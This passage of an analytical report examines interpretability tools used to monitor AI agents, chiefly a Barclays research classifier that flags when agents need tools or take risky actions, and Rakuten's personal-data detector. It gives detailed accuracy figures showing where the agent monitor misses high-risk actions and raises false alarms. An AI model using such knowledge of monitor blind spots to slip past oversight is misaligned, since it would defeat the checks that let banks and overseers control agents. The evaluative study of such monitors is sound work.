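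### Monitoring agents at Barclays

In October 2026, the financial news site Risk.net reported on work at the British bank Barclays in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026). The article's summary calls the system a "research setup". Its developers discussed their method four days later on the site's podcast, in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026). Shater heads AI and machine learning for risk at Barclays, and Tatsat is a director in the same field, according to their profiles on the site.

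Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, give a detailed account of such a method. They studied agents that use tools, for example to look up market data or place a trade. Before each step, their software averages the activations for the last 32 tokens, and a sparse autoencoder converts the result into feature strengths, *z*. A small classifier then estimates whether the step needs a tool:

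probability(tool needed) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *z* + *b*)))

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probability is 0.5 when *w* · *z* + *b* is 0, and 0.88 when it is 2. A second classifier rates the risk of the next tool action as low, medium or high.

The analysts used two open-weight models and a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. The paper reports no test on the bank's own agents or data. The table shows the percentage of steps each method classified correctly. I calculated the last row from the published counts.

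| Task and method | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed: classifier using features | 75.3 | 71.4 |
| Tool needed: classifier using raw activations | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| Risk level: classifier using features | 90.3 | 88.5 |
| Risk level: classifier using raw activations | 94.0 | 96.3 |
| Risk level: always answering "low" | 88.8 | 86.7 |

The 90.3 per cent for risk is only slightly better than the 88.8 per cent that always answering "low" would score. It is more useful to know that the classifier using features caught 49 of the 69 high-risk actions for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma.

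A simpler check, based on a list of tool names, might do better. Once an agent proposes a call, ordinary software can look up the tool's name and hold the call for approval before it runs. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels from keywords in the tools' names, so that "sendemail", for example, counted as high risk. A list of names would therefore reproduce the risk levels in this dataset almost by definition. The paper compares its method with output monitoring only in general terms and does not measure how well a list would do.

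The case for reading activations is stronger when an agent fails to use a tool it needs, because there is no call to check. In one test, GPT-OSS missed 343 needed tool calls, and the classifier flagged about 258 of them. The classifier also raised false alarms on 225 of the 966 held-out steps that needed no tool, so a person reviewing its warnings would see many mistakes.

Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that raw activations gave more accurate results on this dataset, but they prefer features because a reviewer can see what triggered a warning. For Gemma's risk ratings, the strongest features concerned passwords and logging in, which makes sense. For GPT-OSS, they included "motivation / overcoming challenges", from which a reviewer would learn little. Tatsat and Shater don't test whether these labels help anyone make better decisions.

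The risk ratings also transferred poorly to a second benchmark. In one trading example, the classifier rated all five actions as high risk, including looking up account information. Under the analysts' own scheme, only placing the order was high risk.

Earlier work in finance was also experimental. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) applied interpretability methods to GPT-2 and Gemma for tasks such as analysing market sentiment and detecting bias. They believed this was the first such study in finance, but Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024) had already examined a question closer to legal work. In *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, they studied GPT-2 Small's attention when the model was prompted to identify possible violations of fair-lending laws. Neither paper is evidence that a compliance department made better decisions with these methods.

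### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, used an interpretability method in production to remove names, addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the work, which staff from both companies carried out. Goodfire sells interpretability services, so the main account of this success comes from a company with an interest in it.

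The system passes each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that runs alongside the agent's main model. A sparse autoencoder turns the small model's activations into features, and a classifier uses these to label each token as personal data or not. Because the features come from the small model, they don't explain the agent's answers.

For privacy reasons, the team trained the classifier entirely on artificial messages, then tested it on Rakuten's real ones. The classifier using features found more of the personal data in the real messages than classifiers using raw activations did. Goodfire was surprised, because earlier studies had mostly found the opposite. It suggests that the large difference between artificial and real messages, the Japanese text and the relatively small number of features may explain the result. Tatsat and Shater found that classifiers using raw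 activations did better on familiar data, so neither kind is always better.

Goodfire also compared its classifier with asking Llama directly to find the personal data. The classifier had an F1 score of 96 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the prompted model. This shows that the activations contained information that the prompt didn't bring out. But the classifier, unlike the prompted model, had also learned from labelled examples, so access to the activations may not account for the whole gain.

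The team also trained DeBERTa, a smaller language model, to do the same task in the ordinary way. It matched the feature classifier at finding each item's exact boundaries and did better when finding at least half of an item was enough. Rakuten could therefore have achieved similar accuracy without an interpretability method.

Once the small model is running, a company can add classifiers for other kinds of sensitive text at little extra cost and without affecting the existing ones. Goodfire also says that large models with comparable accuracy cost 10 to 500 times as much, though it gives the range as 15 to 500 in a customer story. The published results come from tests before deployment and don't include how much personal data the system has missed in daily use.

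### Successes, failures and simpler tests

A case report can show that a method once led to a discovery that others could check, as with the mismatched training examples. But investigators rarely publish the searches that led nowhere, so case reports can't show how often the method fails. If a team tried a tool on 50 strange behaviours and wrote about only the two it explained, readers would see two successes and no failures.

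A case report also usually doesn't show whether a simpler test would have found the same problem. Anthropic could have run a language-detection program over its training data and listed the pairs in which the prompt and answer were in different languages. The list would also have included legitimate translation exercises, but it might well have exposed the fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report trying this. The descriptions may have been most useful for suggesting what to search for, and an engineer might have thought to search for it without them.

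A company can avoid both problems in its own investigations by logging every attempt, including failures, and by having a second person look for the cause using ordinary tests, without seeing the tool's results.

### Which steps need a specialist

The language-switching case involved several kinds of work:

| Step | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Notice that the answer is in the wrong language | Any user |
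| Change "vodka" to "champagne" and ask again | Any user |
| Train the natural language autoencoder | Specialists with the model's weights and many chips |
| Read the descriptions and look for repeated themes | A careful reader who knows their typical errors |
| Count the languages named in the descriptions | Someone with basic programming skills |
| Search the training data | The developer's staff |
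| Judge whether a prompt and its answer belong together | Someone who reads both languages |

The training step takes the most resources. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Reading the results also takes substantial resources, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Someone therefore has to choose which passages to examine, and a person who knows the subject may choose better than an engineer.

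The company cases also depended on judgements that don't require machine-learning expertise. At Rakuten, someone had to decide what counted as personal data. The Barclays analysts based their risk levels on a rough list of keywords, and a bank's risk officers could write a better one. A buyer in a purchasing department would know that changing a supplier's bank details is riskier than looking up its address. A specialist could build the monitor, but would need that knowledge to train and test it.
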